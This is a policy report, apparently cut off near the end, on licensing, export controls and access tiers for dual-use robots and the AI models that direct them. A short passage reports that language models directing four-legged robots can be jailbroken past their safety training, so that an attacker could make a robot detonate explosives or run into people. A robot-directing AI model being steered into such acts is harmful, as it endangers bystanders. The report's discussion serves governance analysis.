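# Licensing and access tiers for dual-use robots and other AI systems that act in the physical world

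## Robots directed by AI agents, and what a licence does

Physical AI, often called embodied AI, is artificial intelligence that perceives the physical world and acts on it through machines such as robots, drones, driverless vehicles and laboratory equipment. *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team of Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) defines it mainly by continuous feedback, in which the machine acts, senses the result and adjusts. Older factory arms mostly lack this feedback and repeat one programmed path.

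Many of these machines are dual-use, meaning they can serve both civilian and military purposes, or do both good and serious harm. States and companies therefore restrict who may buy, run or command them. One such restriction is the licence, a permission that an authority grants in advance to an identified holder, subject to conditions. Where a licence can apply depends on how a command reaches the machine.

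### From a stated goal to a moving arm

Suppose a hotel manager types "make up the beds on the third floor" and twelve robots set to work. Companies already sell or test the parts of such a system.

The manager sets the goal. The hotel is the operator, the company legally responsible for running the machines, and its first means of control is deciding which employees may give commands. Someone with a stolen password can give commands the same way.

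An AI agent, typically a large language model, then breaks the goal into tasks (go to room 301, strip the bed, fetch a sheet) and keeps track of what remains. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a survey for the research institute Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) expect off-the-shelf language and vision models to do a growing share of this work. They note that Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, has connected its machines to OpenAI's models for this purpose. The planner may therefore come from a different company than the robot. If the planner runs on its supplier's servers, the supplier can refuse a request or close the account. The supplier loses that control once the operator has the model's weights, the trained numbers that make up the model, because the operator can then run it without the supplier.

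A robot model turns each task into motions. In Figure's *Helix*, a slow model handles high-level goals and encodes their meaning as numbers, which a fast model turns into movements 200 times a second. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a version that adds a lower control layer, trained entirely in simulation, and extends the fast model from the upper body to every joint. No person can approve 200 movements a second one by one, but people can intervene before the task starts or stop the robot.

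Other suppliers at this step include Google DeepMind, NVIDIA and the start-up Physical Intelligence. In *Physical AI*, a primer for policymakers published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), VerWey (2026) reports that NVIDIA and Meta give robot models away in the hope that developers will build on them. This helps research, but it also leaves the supplier unable to control who uses the models.

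Controllers, small computers close to the joints, translate the motions into electrical current for the actuators, the parts that turn commands into motion or force, such as motors and grippers. A humanoid has 20 to 30 or more actuators. At this level, the robot's maker can cap speed and force regardless of the commands from the models above, and a bystander can press an emergency stop if the machine has one. VerWey finds that Chinese firms are taking the lead in supplying key robot hardware.

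Fleet software assigns the twelve robots to rooms, gathers reports on their positions and faults, and may distribute updates. The robot maker or a specialist firm supplies the software and the operator uses it, so either the supplier or the operator might be able to halt every robot at once. An intruder who gained the same control could misdirect them all, a danger that the research organisation RAND has explored in a scenario of hijacked robots. Some makers also keep a person available who can command the robot. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that owners of NEO, a home robot from the company 1X, can book a remote expert to supervise unfamiliar tasks.

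### What the machines can do in late 2026

VerWey concluded in February 2026 that robots do best at discrete tasks they have been designed and trained for, and fail when they have to adapt. Humanoids could finish a half marathon but still struggled to find their own way down a street. Rivière and Denain assessed individual tasks the same month. Delivery and warehouse-picking robots were in commercial use, and roboticists interviewed by the pair said the picking robots were more than 99 percent reliable. No robot had attempted to connect all the cables inside a PC case, and furniture assembly was at an early research stage. Robots typically took three to ten times as long as people. Rivière and Denain thought the main bottleneck was transferring skills to unfamiliar objects and places, which few demonstrations showed robots doing.

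Figure published newer evidence on this point on 17 September 2026. It sent robots running its Helix 2.5 model into 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area where it had collected no data, and had them tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. Леви reports in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*, a column in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, that the robots completed 237 of 420 attempts, or 56 percent. A comparison model that Figure trained on the same task data, but not first on its large collection of human behaviour data, succeeded in 8 or 9 percent of attempts, depending on the report.

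Figure scored the trial strictly, according to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026). It fixed the rules beforehand, gave no partial credit and counted any human intervention for safety as a failure. The time limits were looser, at up to a minute for each toy and three minutes for each towel. The robots had practised the same three tasks elsewhere, so the trial tested new homes and new objects but not new kinds of work. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* points out that these are company figures without independent peer review. Still, the result is an advance on Figure's previous model, which depended on data from the places where it would work. VerWey's "fail when forced to adapt" is now too strong for a few household chores, though the robots left nearly half of them unfinished and are still some way from dependable.

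Factories show higher reliability on narrower work, again mostly on the makers' own numbers:

- Aitu, a Chinese sewing-technology company, claims a 97 percent success rate at separating pieces of fabric, for one product category and one fabric type, in Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026), published in July. A month earlier its chief executive had put the robot's efficiency at 20 to 30 percent of a worker's, according to 潮新闻's *人形机器人进厂，效率只有人工3成？* (2026).
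- Humanoids at a Chinese bearing maker succeed more than 98 percent of the time but need 35 to 40 seconds for a loading cycle that takes a skilled worker about 15, according to City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In*, an undated report from 2026. They needed about 15,000 rounds of grasping practice first.
- At BMW's plant in South Carolina a Figure robot loaded 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 hours in 2025, roughly one every 50 seconds. It did that single operation throughout, and Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi* adds that humanoids slow down or stop when the part or its position changes.

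Xinhua also reports that one robot was faster than a worker, tapping holes in seat-belt parts in as little as 12.9 seconds compared with about 18. These trials are not typical of robots in general. The International Federation of Robotics counted five million industrial robots at work in 2025, according to Market Business News, and Rivière and Denain note that most industrial robots follow scripts or a remote human driver.

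The current limits of robots are less reassuring for a regulator than they look. Carrying a dangerous object to a chosen place takes less dexterity than folding towels. It requires mainly navigation, which companies already deploy, and an attacker may not need the high success rate that folding towels demands, because one success in several attempts may be enough.

### Dual-use, and five instruments that people confuse

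Four-legged robots are a good example of dual-use technology. A commercial model that carries a camera around an industrial site at night could carry explosives into a crowd with little change to its hardware. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, count commercial four-legged robots among the immediate risks. Researchers have shown that users can "jailbreak" the language models directing such robots by wording requests to get round the models' safety training. Perlo and colleagues warn that an attacker could use jailbreaking to make a robot detonate explosives or run into people. This may happen even if the seller did nothing wrong and the buyer was honest at the time of purchase.

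Five different instruments might apply to that robot. Details vary by country, but the general pattern is this:

| Instrument | Who grants or imposes it | When | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export licence | The exporting state's trade-control authority, to an exporter | Before goods, software or technology leave the country | Fines, prison, loss of the right to export |
| Import or market ban | A government, against a product, a maker or a country of origin | Before entry or sale | Seizure of the goods, fines for importers and sellers |
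| Product certificate | An approved testing body or, for many products, the manufacturer itself | Before a model goes on sale | Withdrawal or recall of the product, fines |
| Operating permit | An aviation, road or local authority, to an operator | Before the machine runs in a given place or manner | Suspension or loss of the permit, fines |
| Access tier | The company that runs a service, to a user | At sign-up, or when the user asks for more capability | A lower tier or a closed account |

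The robot could be subject to all of these controls. Its maker certifies that the design meets safety rules, but this certification doesn't cover who will buy it. If the robot or a component is on a control list (a legal list of items that may not leave the country without a licence), the exporter applies for a licence, and the authority considers who will end up with the robot (the end user) and what they will use it for (the end use). The destination country may have banned the brand, in which case the export licence has no effect there. The buyer may then need an operating permit before the robot patrols a public pavement. If the robot relies on an AI model that runs on someone else's servers, the model's supplier decides how much of its capability the buyer can use.

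Export licences and operating permits are licences in the strict sense. A ban forbids an activity, although a government may grant exemptions. A certificate applies to a design, so honest and dishonest buyers get the same certified machine. An access tier is a private company's decision under a contract. The company can withdraw access within minutes without going to court, which makes this the fastest of the five controls. It is also the easiest to evade where a rival offers the same model with fewer checks.

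Confusing these instruments leads people to expect the wrong things from new rules, including those that China and the United States issued for robots in 2026. A measure that stops a robot at the border does not remove robots of the same model already working inside the country. Using several instruments together can also cause problems. Perlo and colleagues find that the European Union's AI Act and machinery rules already overlap in ways that confuse the companies that must follow them.

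### Permission in advance, or liability afterwards

A state could do without most of this and instead let anyone run any robot, then make whoever causes harm pay for it. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, the economist Steven Shavell (1984) lists four factors that determine whether liability or regulation works better: whether the authority or the private party knows more about the risk, whether the party could pay for the harm in full, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to administer.

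The case for liability is stronger than advocates of licensing tend to admit. In the basic model in *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008), a party spends *x* on care, and an accident that does harm *h* happens with probability *p(x)*, which falls as *x* rises. The best level of care for society minimises *x + p(x)h*. If the party must pay *h* whenever an accident happens, that total is also its own expected cost, so it chooses the best level without being told to. No official has to know anything about robots, because the court only has to observe the harm.

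The argument fails when the party cannot pay for the damage. Suppose a firm has assets of $2 million and its machines could do $50 million of damage (the numbers are invented). A $100,000 safety upgrade would cut the chance of the accident from 1 percent to 0.1 percent. This would lower expected harm by $450,000, so the upgrade is worthwhile for society. But the firm can lose no more than its $2 million, so the upgrade saves it only $18,000 in expected payments, and it will skip the upgrade. Economists call such a firm judgment-proof. Deaths widen the gap, since no payment compensates the person who died.

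Liability also fails when nobody can find the culprit. If courts catch one offender in ten, Shavell's remedy is to multiply damages by ten, which restores the expected payment. The firm above would then owe $500 million but have only $2 million. Limited assets and difficulty finding the offender each undermine the remedy for the other. The command chain makes tracing harder because, after an accident, the operator can blame the planner, the planner's supplier can blame the robot model, and the victim has to prove which of them caused the injury.

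Fleet size raises a further problem that gets less attention. Under the negligence rule, the dominant form of liability, a party pays only if it was careless. Shavell shows that such a party takes proper care each time it acts but acts too often, because the harm that remains despite its care falls on others. A careful robot operator therefore has no reason to count that remaining harm when it decides whether to run fifty machines or five thousand. An operating permit can cap the number of machines.

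Requiring permission in advance imposes costs on every applicant, including the great majority who would never have hurt anyone, whereas liability costs nothing to administer until harm occurs. Liability is expensive after that, and Shavell cites estimates of a dollar or more in administrative costs for each dollar that reaches a victim. A licensing authority must also know which precautions work. When robots' abilities change within months, the maker will usually know more than the official, and a rule based on last year's machine can forbid a safer design. Some measures fall between licensing and ordinary liability. Shavell lists minimum assets as a condition of taking part in a dangerous activity, and vicarious liability, which makes a solvent party liable for harm caused by a poor one over which it has some control. If a robot maker had to pay for its customers' accidents, it would start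 vetting customers even without a licensing office.

Shavell broadly concluded in 1984 that the law is mostly sensible in using liability for ordinary accidents and direct rules for major hazards to health or the environment. By that test, liability suits a bed-making robot that breaks a lamp, since the owner sees the damage and knows whose robot did it. Large fleets of strong machines in public places look more like major hazards, and so does anything an attacker could turn on a crowd. A licence requirement does little by itself to stop an attacker, because he will not apply. It stops him only if a supplier must check for a licence before providing something he needs, whether the robot, a component or the use of a model.

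## Which part of the system can be controlled

Making a supplier check for a licence achieves little if the buyer can get the same thing next door, so much depends on which item the rule covers. The usual starting point is the debate over AI chips. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry and colleagues argue that computing power gives governments a handle on AI because it has four properties:

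- Detectability: training a large model often takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a great deal of electricity, which is hard to hide.
- Excludability: a chip is a physical object, so whoever holds it can keep others from using it.
- Quantifiability: officials can measure computing power, ask for reports on it and verify them.
- Concentrated supply: a handful of firms dominate key steps such as chip design, fabrication and the lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

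These properties give a government what Sastry and colleagues call visibility, the ability to track who develops and uses advanced AI, and allocation, the ability to influence who builds which systems and when. Each property is much less useful without the others. A government that can count an item but not withhold it may know how many exist but can't limit who gets them. If it can withhold the item but not detect it, it may refuse a sale and never learn that the buyer went elsewhere.

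Sastry and colleagues rated computing power and noted that access to data, algorithms and trained models is much harder to restrict. The table below extends their test to six layers of a robot system. The ratings and reasons are this report's own assessment. "Yes" means that a layer can be controlled well enough to base a licence on it, though it may still leak.

| Layer | Can an authority detect it? | Can someone withhold it? | Can an authority count it? | Do few firms supply it? |
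|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training chips | Partly: large clusters stand out, but robot models need smaller ones | Yes: they are physical goods, though smugglers and rental services weaken the control | Yes: each chip is a unit with a known performance | Yes: a few firms dominate design and fabrication |
| Onboard chips | No: they fit in a bag and look like other electronics | Partly: shops sell similar chips for gaming | Partly: makers know their sales but not what buyers do with the chips | Partly: NVIDIA's boards are common, but other chips work |
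| Joints and other components | No: car and aircraft makers order many of the same parts | Partly: only a few parts lack easy substitutes | Partly: a count of parts does not reveal how many robots they went into | Mixed: a few precision parts yes, most parts no |
| Whole robots | Partly: customs can spot a shipment, but a robot indoors is out of sight | Yes at the first sale, hardly at all at resale | Yes: serial numbers would allow it, if anyone kept a register | Mixed: few firms for industrial arms, many for humanoids |
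| Model weights | No: copying a file leaves no public trace | Only before the developer publishes them | No: nobody knows how many copies exist | Partly: few firms train strong models, but anyone can pass on a copy |
| Online access to models or fleet software | Yes for the supplier, which sees the requests; no for a state without its help | Yes: the supplier can close an account | Yes: the supplier can count accounts and connected machines | Partly: it depends on how good the free alternatives are |

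Online access rates well in the table, but that rating depends on the row above it. A supplier's refusal does little to hinder a user who can download a free model of similar ability. Fleet software that the robot's maker has tied to its own machines is harder to replace, so it is a more reliable place for a check than the model that plans the tasks.

### Chips for training and chips on board

Controls on training chips are less effective for robot models than for the largest language models. An energy estimate in a copy of NVIDIA's model card for GR00T N1.7, a robot model from April 2026, shows that the training run used 64 machines with four processors each for 120 hours. That is 256 chips for five days, whereas Sastry and colleagues were considering runs with thousands of chips. At an assumed price of $5 per chip per hour, the run would cost about $154,000. The estimate has no separate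 entry for the ready-made vision and language model inside GR00T, so the true total was higher, but other developers can also start from a ready-made model.

Developers can also use chips remotely without owning them, which controls on shipments alone don't prevent. The United States restricted Chinese firms' remote access to NVIDIA's advanced chips in November 2026, according to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026). People also evade the controls on shipments. A headline carried by NDTV Profit's *NVIDIA's Latest Robotics Breakthrough Aims To Take Humanoid Robots From Simulation* (2026) reported that a contractor for the server maker Super Micro had pleaded guilty in a $2.5 billion case of AI-chip diversion linked to China.

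The chip inside the robot is a worse candidate for control. VerWey finds that off-the-shelf electronics have more than enough computing power for most current robots. A rule strict enough to keep such chips from robot builders would have to cover much of the consumer electronics trade.

### Robots and their parts

Most robot parts are commodities. VerWey describes each robot company as choosing its own components, with no standard design across the industry. For many makers, batteries from China's CATL, cameras from Japan's Sony and small control chips from the Dutch firm NXP are sufficient. Robot orders alone rarely sustain a supplier, so nearly all of these firms also sell to other industries, such as cars and aerospace. A licence requirement on ordinary parts would therefore fall mainly on buyers outside robotics. Because there is no standard design, an inspector who knows how many motors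 a factory bought still can't tell how many robots it built.

There are exceptions. Financial analysts whom VerWey cites name three parts that manufacturers cannot yet produce in the volumes humanoids would need:

- planetary roller screws, which turn a motor's rotation into a strong push in a straight line;
- six-dimensional torque sensors, which measure force and twist along every axis;
- tactile sensors, which give a robot's fingers a sense of touch.

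Precision gears are a different kind of chokepoint. The Japanese firm Harmonic Drive Systems holds 80 percent of the market for the type it makes, which gives Japan significant leverage over the supply of that type.

A shortage of roller screws limits how many humanoids an industry can build in a year, but it does not stop a group that wants one robot. It also has little effect on wheeled platforms, which according to VerWey's list need two to four drive motors and perhaps a lift. Component controls are therefore much more useful for slowing a rival country's mass production than for stopping a small group of attackers. They may also not work for long, because Chinese firms such as Leaderdrive are already gaining market share in China.

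Whole robots look more promising. Bloomberg reports that Chinese firms accounted for 97 percent of the humanoids shipped in the first three quarters of 2026. But that is concentration by country, while Sastry and colleagues were describing concentration by firm. VerWey cites a count of at least 38 companies developing 47 humanoids, with at least twice as many of these firms in China as in the United States. The Chinese government can put all the Chinese firms under a single rule, and from 29 December 2026 it will require export licences for some humanoids, certain joints and related software. Other governments can refuse to let the robots in, but they cannot decide who else gets them.

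Industrial arms show the opposite pattern. Four firms (ABB of Switzerland, FANUC and Yaskawa of Japan, and KUKA, a German company under Chinese ownership) hold an estimated 75 percent of the world market. Only a few companies would have to check their customers, but several governments would have to agree on what the checks should cover. The 97 percent figure also applies only to humanoids, which VerWey estimates probably account for under 1 percent of the industry's revenue, and other robots can do harm too.

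Robot counts are unreliable, even though robots are large and expensive and should be easy to count. VerWey recalls that Foxconn, the electronics manufacturer, announced in 2011 that it would have a million robots in its factories by 2014, but it had only 40,000 by 2016. Firms define robots differently, and outsiders cannot check their totals. In February 2026 VerWey put all humanoid shipments in the hundreds, while Bloomberg reported in November that Chinese companies such as Unitree had sold thousands to researchers and other robot makers. Rapid growth could explain some of that gap, but nobody can tell how much without a register.

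### Robot models that anyone can download

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. The best-known open-weight families in robotics are NVIDIA's GR00T and Physical Intelligence's π series.

GR00T N1.7 has three billion parameters, which is small by the standards of language models. It takes in camera images, a written instruction and the positions of the robot's joints, and returns a short sequence of movements. According to *NVIDIA Isaac GR00T N1.7* (2026), NVIDIA trained it on 20,854 hours of first-person video recorded by people, and tested it on a two-armed rig and on robots from two Chinese makers, Unitree and AgiBot. NVIDIA presented a successor, GR00T 2, in November 2026 and promised to release its weights in December. As of 18 November, the company had not announced a licence, according to Maldonado's *Nvidia abre el software de GR00T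 2 para robots en diciembre* (2026).

According to LLM Reference's *pi 0.5*, Physical Intelligence published π0.5 under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that permits commercial use. *HWAM* (2026), a paper on controlling humanoids, names π0.7 as the successor to π0.5 and describes it as better at transferring skills between kinds of robot. The copies and adaptations discussed here are of π0.5.

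NVIDIA has loosened its terms with almost every release. NVIDIA's *GR00T-N1.5-3B* limits that earlier version to non-commercial use. The model card for N1.7 points to the *NVIDIA Open Model License Agreement* (2025), which permits commercial use with conditions. A user who disables a safety guardrail without replacing it with a similar one automatically loses the licence. NVIDIA may also revise the terms to comply with new laws, and users must then accept the revision or stop using the model. In principle, a future robot law could therefore affect people who downloaded the model years earlier.

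The *NVIDIA Open Model Agreement* (2026), issued in April, contains neither of these clauses. The new licence is irrevocable, except for users who bring certain copyright or patent suits. It still requires users to obey export law, including American limits on destinations, end users and end uses. NVIDIA has already applied it to a version of N1.7 that it adapted to pick up apples and released in July.

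Even users who want to comply may struggle to find out what they have agreed to. In *License not Apache 2.0*, a post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, hrayo712 asked why one NVIDIA page offered N1.7 under Apache 2.0 while another named NVIDIA's own licence. Hugging Face's *π₀.₅ (Pi05)* shows that someone there converted π0.5 to another format and labelled the result with the licence for Gemma, a family of Google models.

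#### What a holder can do offline

Under NVIDIA's instructions for N1.7, the user downloads the files and starts a program on a local computer. The robot's software sends images and joint positions to that program and gets movements back. Running the model this way requires no connection to NVIDIA, so the company does not see what the robot is told to do and has no user account to close. The user can also fine-tune the model (train it further on recordings of a particular robot doing a particular job) on a single processor.

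The hardware is within reach of a small company or a committed hobbyist:

- To run N1.7 inside a robot, the builder fits a Jetson, a compact computer that NVIDIA sells for machines. The model card gives 10.7 predictions a second on the newer Thor board and 4.6 on the older Orin. Jetson AI Lab's *Isaac GR00T N1.7 on Jetson Thor* explains how to reach 25 on the Thor by storing the model's numbers less precisely, with no measurable loss of success.
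- On a desktop, a gaming card may do. The contributors to *rskill gr00t n17 libero* compressed part of an N1.7 variant and ran it on a card with 8 gigabytes of memory, although only with a simulated robot.
- The user need not buy from NVIDIA. An adaptation of Physical Intelligence's model, *pi0.5*, runs on AMD processors with at least 32 gigabytes.
- Fine-tuning takes more memory for a short time. Seeed Studio's *Fine-tune GR00T N1.6 for LeRobot SO-101 Arm and Deploy on AGX Orin* recommends renting a server with over 48 gigabytes, then moving the finished model to an Orin board, where it controls a small arm that picks fruit off a plate.

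In that last example, the server provider is the only outside company that could notice anything, and it would see an ordinary training job.

### Whether open weights defeat control of the software

Nobody can recall a copy of a model's weights once someone else has it. The uploader of *pi0.5 base* converted Physical Intelligence's weights into a file format that the company had not published, and posted the result for download. If Physical Intelligence deleted its own files, that copy would remain, along with any private ones. If NVIDIA revoked a licence, the holder would only be in breach of contract, and NVIDIA would have to discover the breach before it could sue. The export clause has the same weakness. It gives law-abiding companies a reason to be careful, but it is unlikely to deter someone planning an attack, who has already accepted worse risks than a lawsuit in California.

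Defenders of open release can answer that weights do nothing without a robot, and that getting them to work on a particular robot can be difficult. Physical Intelligence warns that some of the model versions it has published might be quite sensitive to how a user has set up the robot, though it did get them working on a two-armed station that was not in the training data. Teaching a robot a task also takes data. To teach a Unitree humanoid to put an apple on a plate, NVIDIA's staff or contractors wore a headset and steered the robot through the task 402 times (NVIDIA, *GR00T-N1.7-ApplePnP-V1*, 2026). VerWey says real-world data is expensive to collect and, in some cases, doesn't exist.

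Maintenance is another point of control, because a maker or parts dealer can refuse to help a suspicious customer. Downloading an AI model does not provide the parts or help needed to repair a gearbox. When a part fails, it is slow and costly to work out whether wear, the surroundings or poor manufacturing caused it. VerWey notes that robotics mostly lacks the service businesses that shorten such delays in other industries.

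The part of this answer that concerns data is weakening quickly. NVIDIA tested GR00T 2 on 50 tasks that the robot had not practised, and Infobae's *Nvidia presentó un modelo de IA que enseña a robots* (2026) gives the results:

| Demonstrations per task | Average success |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| One | 71% |
| Five | 95% |

The five demonstrations came to less than three minutes of robot data, and the extra training took about half an hour on one gaming card. NVIDIA had picked the 50 tasks from those on which the model already exceeded 80 percent after five demonstrations, so these figures favor the model and are a poor guide to how it would do on a task chosen at random. The model also has no direct sense of touch and sometimes misses a half-turned screw. But where it does well, a holder may need a few minutes of demonstrations instead of hours. NVIDIA has also published 100,000 hours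 of the human video it collected, and plans to release its method for moving skills from one robot to another.

Finding a suitable robot body is getting easier too. NVIDIA now promotes reference humanoids, which are complete designs ready for its models. Unitree is due to sell one from late 2026, according to Tech Edition's *NVIDIA builds open Isaac GR00T humanoid reference design for robotics research*. A second, from Agile Robots, is due in early 2027, and NDTV Profit reports NVIDIA's claim that it cuts setup from several weeks to days. These products remove much of the skilled work once needed to turn a downloaded model into a working robot, but their sellers can still ask who the customer is.

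On balance, open weights defeat control of the software for anyone who already has a suitable robot. They don't remove controls on acquiring the robot, which matter more because the model can't run on just any machine. The maintenance argument applies to a company that runs an unlicensed fleet for months, but hardly to a single attack, which may be over before anything wears out.

How much is lost depends on the harm. Withholding GR00T would do little to prevent attacks that need only navigation. But a published model could give an attacker an ability they lacked for work that needs hands, such as assembling a device or handling dangerous samples.

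Suppliers may still be able to check requests online when a robot does a long job. NVIDIA pairs GR00T 2 with a separate language model that splits the job into steps, and robots using this planner assembled toys in at least 97 of 100 attempts. A supplier that hosts the planner can refuse requests, but users can avoid this by downloading an open planner, though they then have to run a second model themselves.

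Anyone who wants to withhold the weights must therefore do so before release. At that stage, the developer can test how much the model would help someone with harmful aims, and either keep the most capable version on its own servers or publish it. Today that choice is largely the developer's, and a developer that sells the chips the model runs on has a commercial reason to publish.

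## How control lists decide which robots need a licence

A government cannot recall a published robot model, but it can still stop a robot at the border if its customs officers know which robots to stop. Control lists identify those robots. They mostly describe goods by capability, because a list of brand names would be out of date as soon as a maker renamed a product.

### How a list entry works

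The Wassenaar Arrangement, a forum of 42 states that coordinate their export lists for arms and dual-use goods, has agreed on an entry for robots. The United States includes this entry in its Commerce Control List as 2B007.

For this entry, a robot is a programmable mechanism with several functions that can position or orient materials, parts or tools in three dimensions, using at least three servo devices (motors under precise control). Most factory arms fit this definition, but very few need a licence under the entry, because it covers a robot only if it was specially designed for places where munitions might explode, can withstand a radiation dose above 5,000 grays, or can work at altitudes above 30,000 metres. A note exempts robots for paint-spraying booths, which also have to avoid igniting vapour.

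These thresholds suit a robot that handles shells or reactor fuel. A four-legged robot with a camera and no arm barely fits the definition of a manipulating mechanism and would meet none of the thresholds.

The Wassenaar entry for drones, 9A012 in the American list, is closer to everyday products. It covers drones that can fly beyond the operator's sight and stay up for an hour or more. It also covers drones that can stay up for between 30 minutes and an hour if they can take off and fly stably in gusts of 46.3 km/h.

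No list can name every item that might do harm, so most export laws add a catch-all. Under American rules, an exporter needs a licence even for an unlisted item if it knows that the buyer will use it for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or for certain missiles and drones. Knowledge includes awareness that such use is highly probable, and the authority can also tell an exporter that a particular sale needs a licence. Article 12 of China's Export Control Law is similar but also covers terrorism and threats to national security. Catch-alls depend on what the seller knows, so they are weak against an attacker who carefully hides the intended use.

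The best-known thresholds for large drones come from the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal arrangement among 35 states. A drone that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres falls into Category I, and members have agreed to a strong presumption against exporting it. Drones with that range but a smaller payload fall into Category II, which members judge case by case. Members also have to consider the trade-off between range and payload. A drone advertised as carrying 400 kilograms over 600 kilometres may be able to carry 500 kilograms over 300 with less fuel, which would put it in Category I.

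The regime is not a treaty, and each member interprets it for itself. In 2020 the United States decided to treat Category I drones that fly slower than 800 km/h as if they belonged to Category II. In September 2025 it began reviewing exports of large military drones like exports of crewed aircraft rather than missiles. The limits of 300 kilometres and 500 kilograms did not change, but exceeding them now matters less for American exporters.

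None of these entries deals with machines that work together. In a November 2018 notice, the US Commerce Department asked for comments on 14 categories of emerging technology that might need export controls. The robotics category included "swarming technology", micro-drones and self-assembling robots, but the notice imposed no controls. The separate US Munitions List already covered drone flight-control systems with swarming capability. A civilian entry would have to describe swarming precisely enough for an ordinary exporter to check a product against it, and the notice contained no such description.

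### China's entry for legged robots

China belongs to neither Wassenaar nor the missile regime and has written its own control-list entry. On 30 November 2026 its commerce ministry and customs administration announced export controls on legged robots, to take effect on 29 December. 吴 (2026), *商务部、海关总署：对部分腿式机器人相关物项实施出口管制*, reproduces the Chinese text, which settles some points on which English-language reports disagree.

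The announcement defines a legged robot as a mobile robot that moves on one or more legs. It sets separate thresholds for footed robots and for wheel-legged robots, which combine legs with wheels:

| Characteristic | Footed robots | Wheel-legged robots |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 80 kg or more at rated load with battery, or 65 kg or more without battery | Same |
| Stable operation in heat or cold | At 55 °C or above, or at −30 °C or below | Same |
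| Communications | Radio set or satellite link | Same |
| Top speed | 20 km/h or more | 25 km/h or more |
| Maximum range | 15 km or more | 25 km or more |
| Longest jump | 60 cm or more | 100 cm or more |
| Highest obstacle climbed | 30 cm or more | 80 cm or more |

A robot needs a licence if it has any one of these characteristics. The entry does not cover robots that only have wheels, although AP describes the second set of thresholds as applying to "wheeled robots".

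A radio set alone is enough to trigger control, a point missing from AP's list of criteria. The announcement does not define the Chinese word it uses, 电台, which usually means a radio station or a dedicated transmitter-receiver and is narrower than the ordinary word for wireless. If Wi-Fi counted, nearly every commercial robot dog would need a licence and the other six thresholds would have almost no purpose, so the narrow reading is more plausible. It also fits the view of Rui Ma, a China technology analyst quoted by AP, that the rules are unlikely to affect Unitree's many small research models. Still, an exporter whose robot carries a long-range data radio would be unwise to ship it without asking the ministry.

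An ordinary humanoid needs no licence under this entry, however fast it runs. A note to the entry excludes one-legged and two-legged robots unless they can be joined together into a controlled robot, which ordinary humanoids can't. AP is therefore right about the hardware when it calls finished humanoids "broadly exempted", though Bloomberg's report in The Straits Times describes the measure as a curb on some of China's most advanced humanoids.

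The exemption covers only hardware, however. The announcement also controls software and technology specially designed for "all types" of legged robots, which by its definition include humanoids. A Chinese firm could therefore export a humanoid without a licence but still need one to send its foreign partner the motion-control technology. The announcement leaves unclear how exporters should treat the operating system already installed on an exempt humanoid, and a strict reading that required a licence for it would undo much of the exemption.

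The software entry covers four kinds of product:

- robot operating systems;
- simulation systems;
- platforms that link cloud servers, nearby computers and robots;
- systems for collecting data and training models.

The technology entry has ten items. Three cover the design of robot arms, dexterous hands and flexible joints, and two cover sensors and combining their data. The rest are motion control, task decision-making, interaction with people, navigation, and coordinating several robots as a swarm. China has put swarming on a civilian list eight years after the American notice, but only for legged robots and without specifying how many robots make a swarm or how closely they must cooperate. The exemption for basic research covers motion-control technology but not swarm technology.

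A separate entry covers integrated joints, which combine a motor, gears, position sensor and drive electronics in one unit. It applies only to joints that have a maximum torque above 200 newton-metres, produce more than 100 newton-metres per kilogram, and are specially designed for a robot that the hardware entry controls. It therefore does not restrict exports from China of joints made for exempt humanoids.

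The ministry says it controls these items because they have military uses such as reconnaissance and bomb disposal. Global Times (2026) reports that it also promised to approve applications that meet the rules. Other motives are likely too. Ma pointed to China's growing awareness of its leverage in manufacturing supply chains, and the announcement came about two weeks before a planned summit between Xi and Trump. Still, the thresholds look more like an attempt to single out rugged, fast or long-range machines than an attempt to restrict sales in general. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AP much the same, though he thought Beijing also wanted control over core components and software.

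#### Classifying the Unitree B2

The B2 is a four-legged industrial robot from Unitree. CNA's *China imposes export controls on certain robots, Unitree shares plunge* reports that the B2's published specifications exceed the new speed threshold. Unitree gives its top speed as more than 6 metres per second (21.6 km/h), and the limit is 20 km/h. The exemption for two-legged robots does not apply, so the B2 needs a licence, and an exporter would not need to check any further.

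A robot's classification can also depend on test conditions. Unitree claims that the B2 has a range of more than 20 kilometres without a load and more than 15 with a 20-kilogram load, which puts it over the 15-kilometre limit by either figure. But the announcement does not specify the load for this test, so the maker of a weaker robot could choose a load heavy enough to bring its range below the limit.

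The weight limit is harder to apply because "total weight at rated load" could mean the robot alone or the robot plus its load. The B2 weighs about 60 kilograms with its battery and can walk with a load of more than 40, so it is under the 80-kilogram limit on the first reading and over it on the second. AP reads the phrase as the robot's own weight with batteries, and the announcement does not explain it. The B2 is covered either way because of its speed and range, but the reading could determine whether a slower robot built to carry heavy loads is covered.

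### The American listing

The United States used a different kind of list in July 2026. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must approve most electronic devices that emit radio signals before anyone may import, market or sell them. It may not approve equipment on its Covered List, and on 28 July it added "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices" to that list. A panel of national security agencies convened by the White House chose these devices, and the FCC (2026) concluded that the law required it to list them.

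A robot falls under the listing only if it meets every part of a definition that Mondaq reproduces. It must:

- move on the ground;
- work at a distance from a human operator, following commands or sensor data;
- weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms), including any docking station;
- carry a sensor that perceives its surroundings;
- have a network connection of at least 200 kilobits per second;
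- use software, on board or remote, that controls its movement, perception, data collection or remote command.

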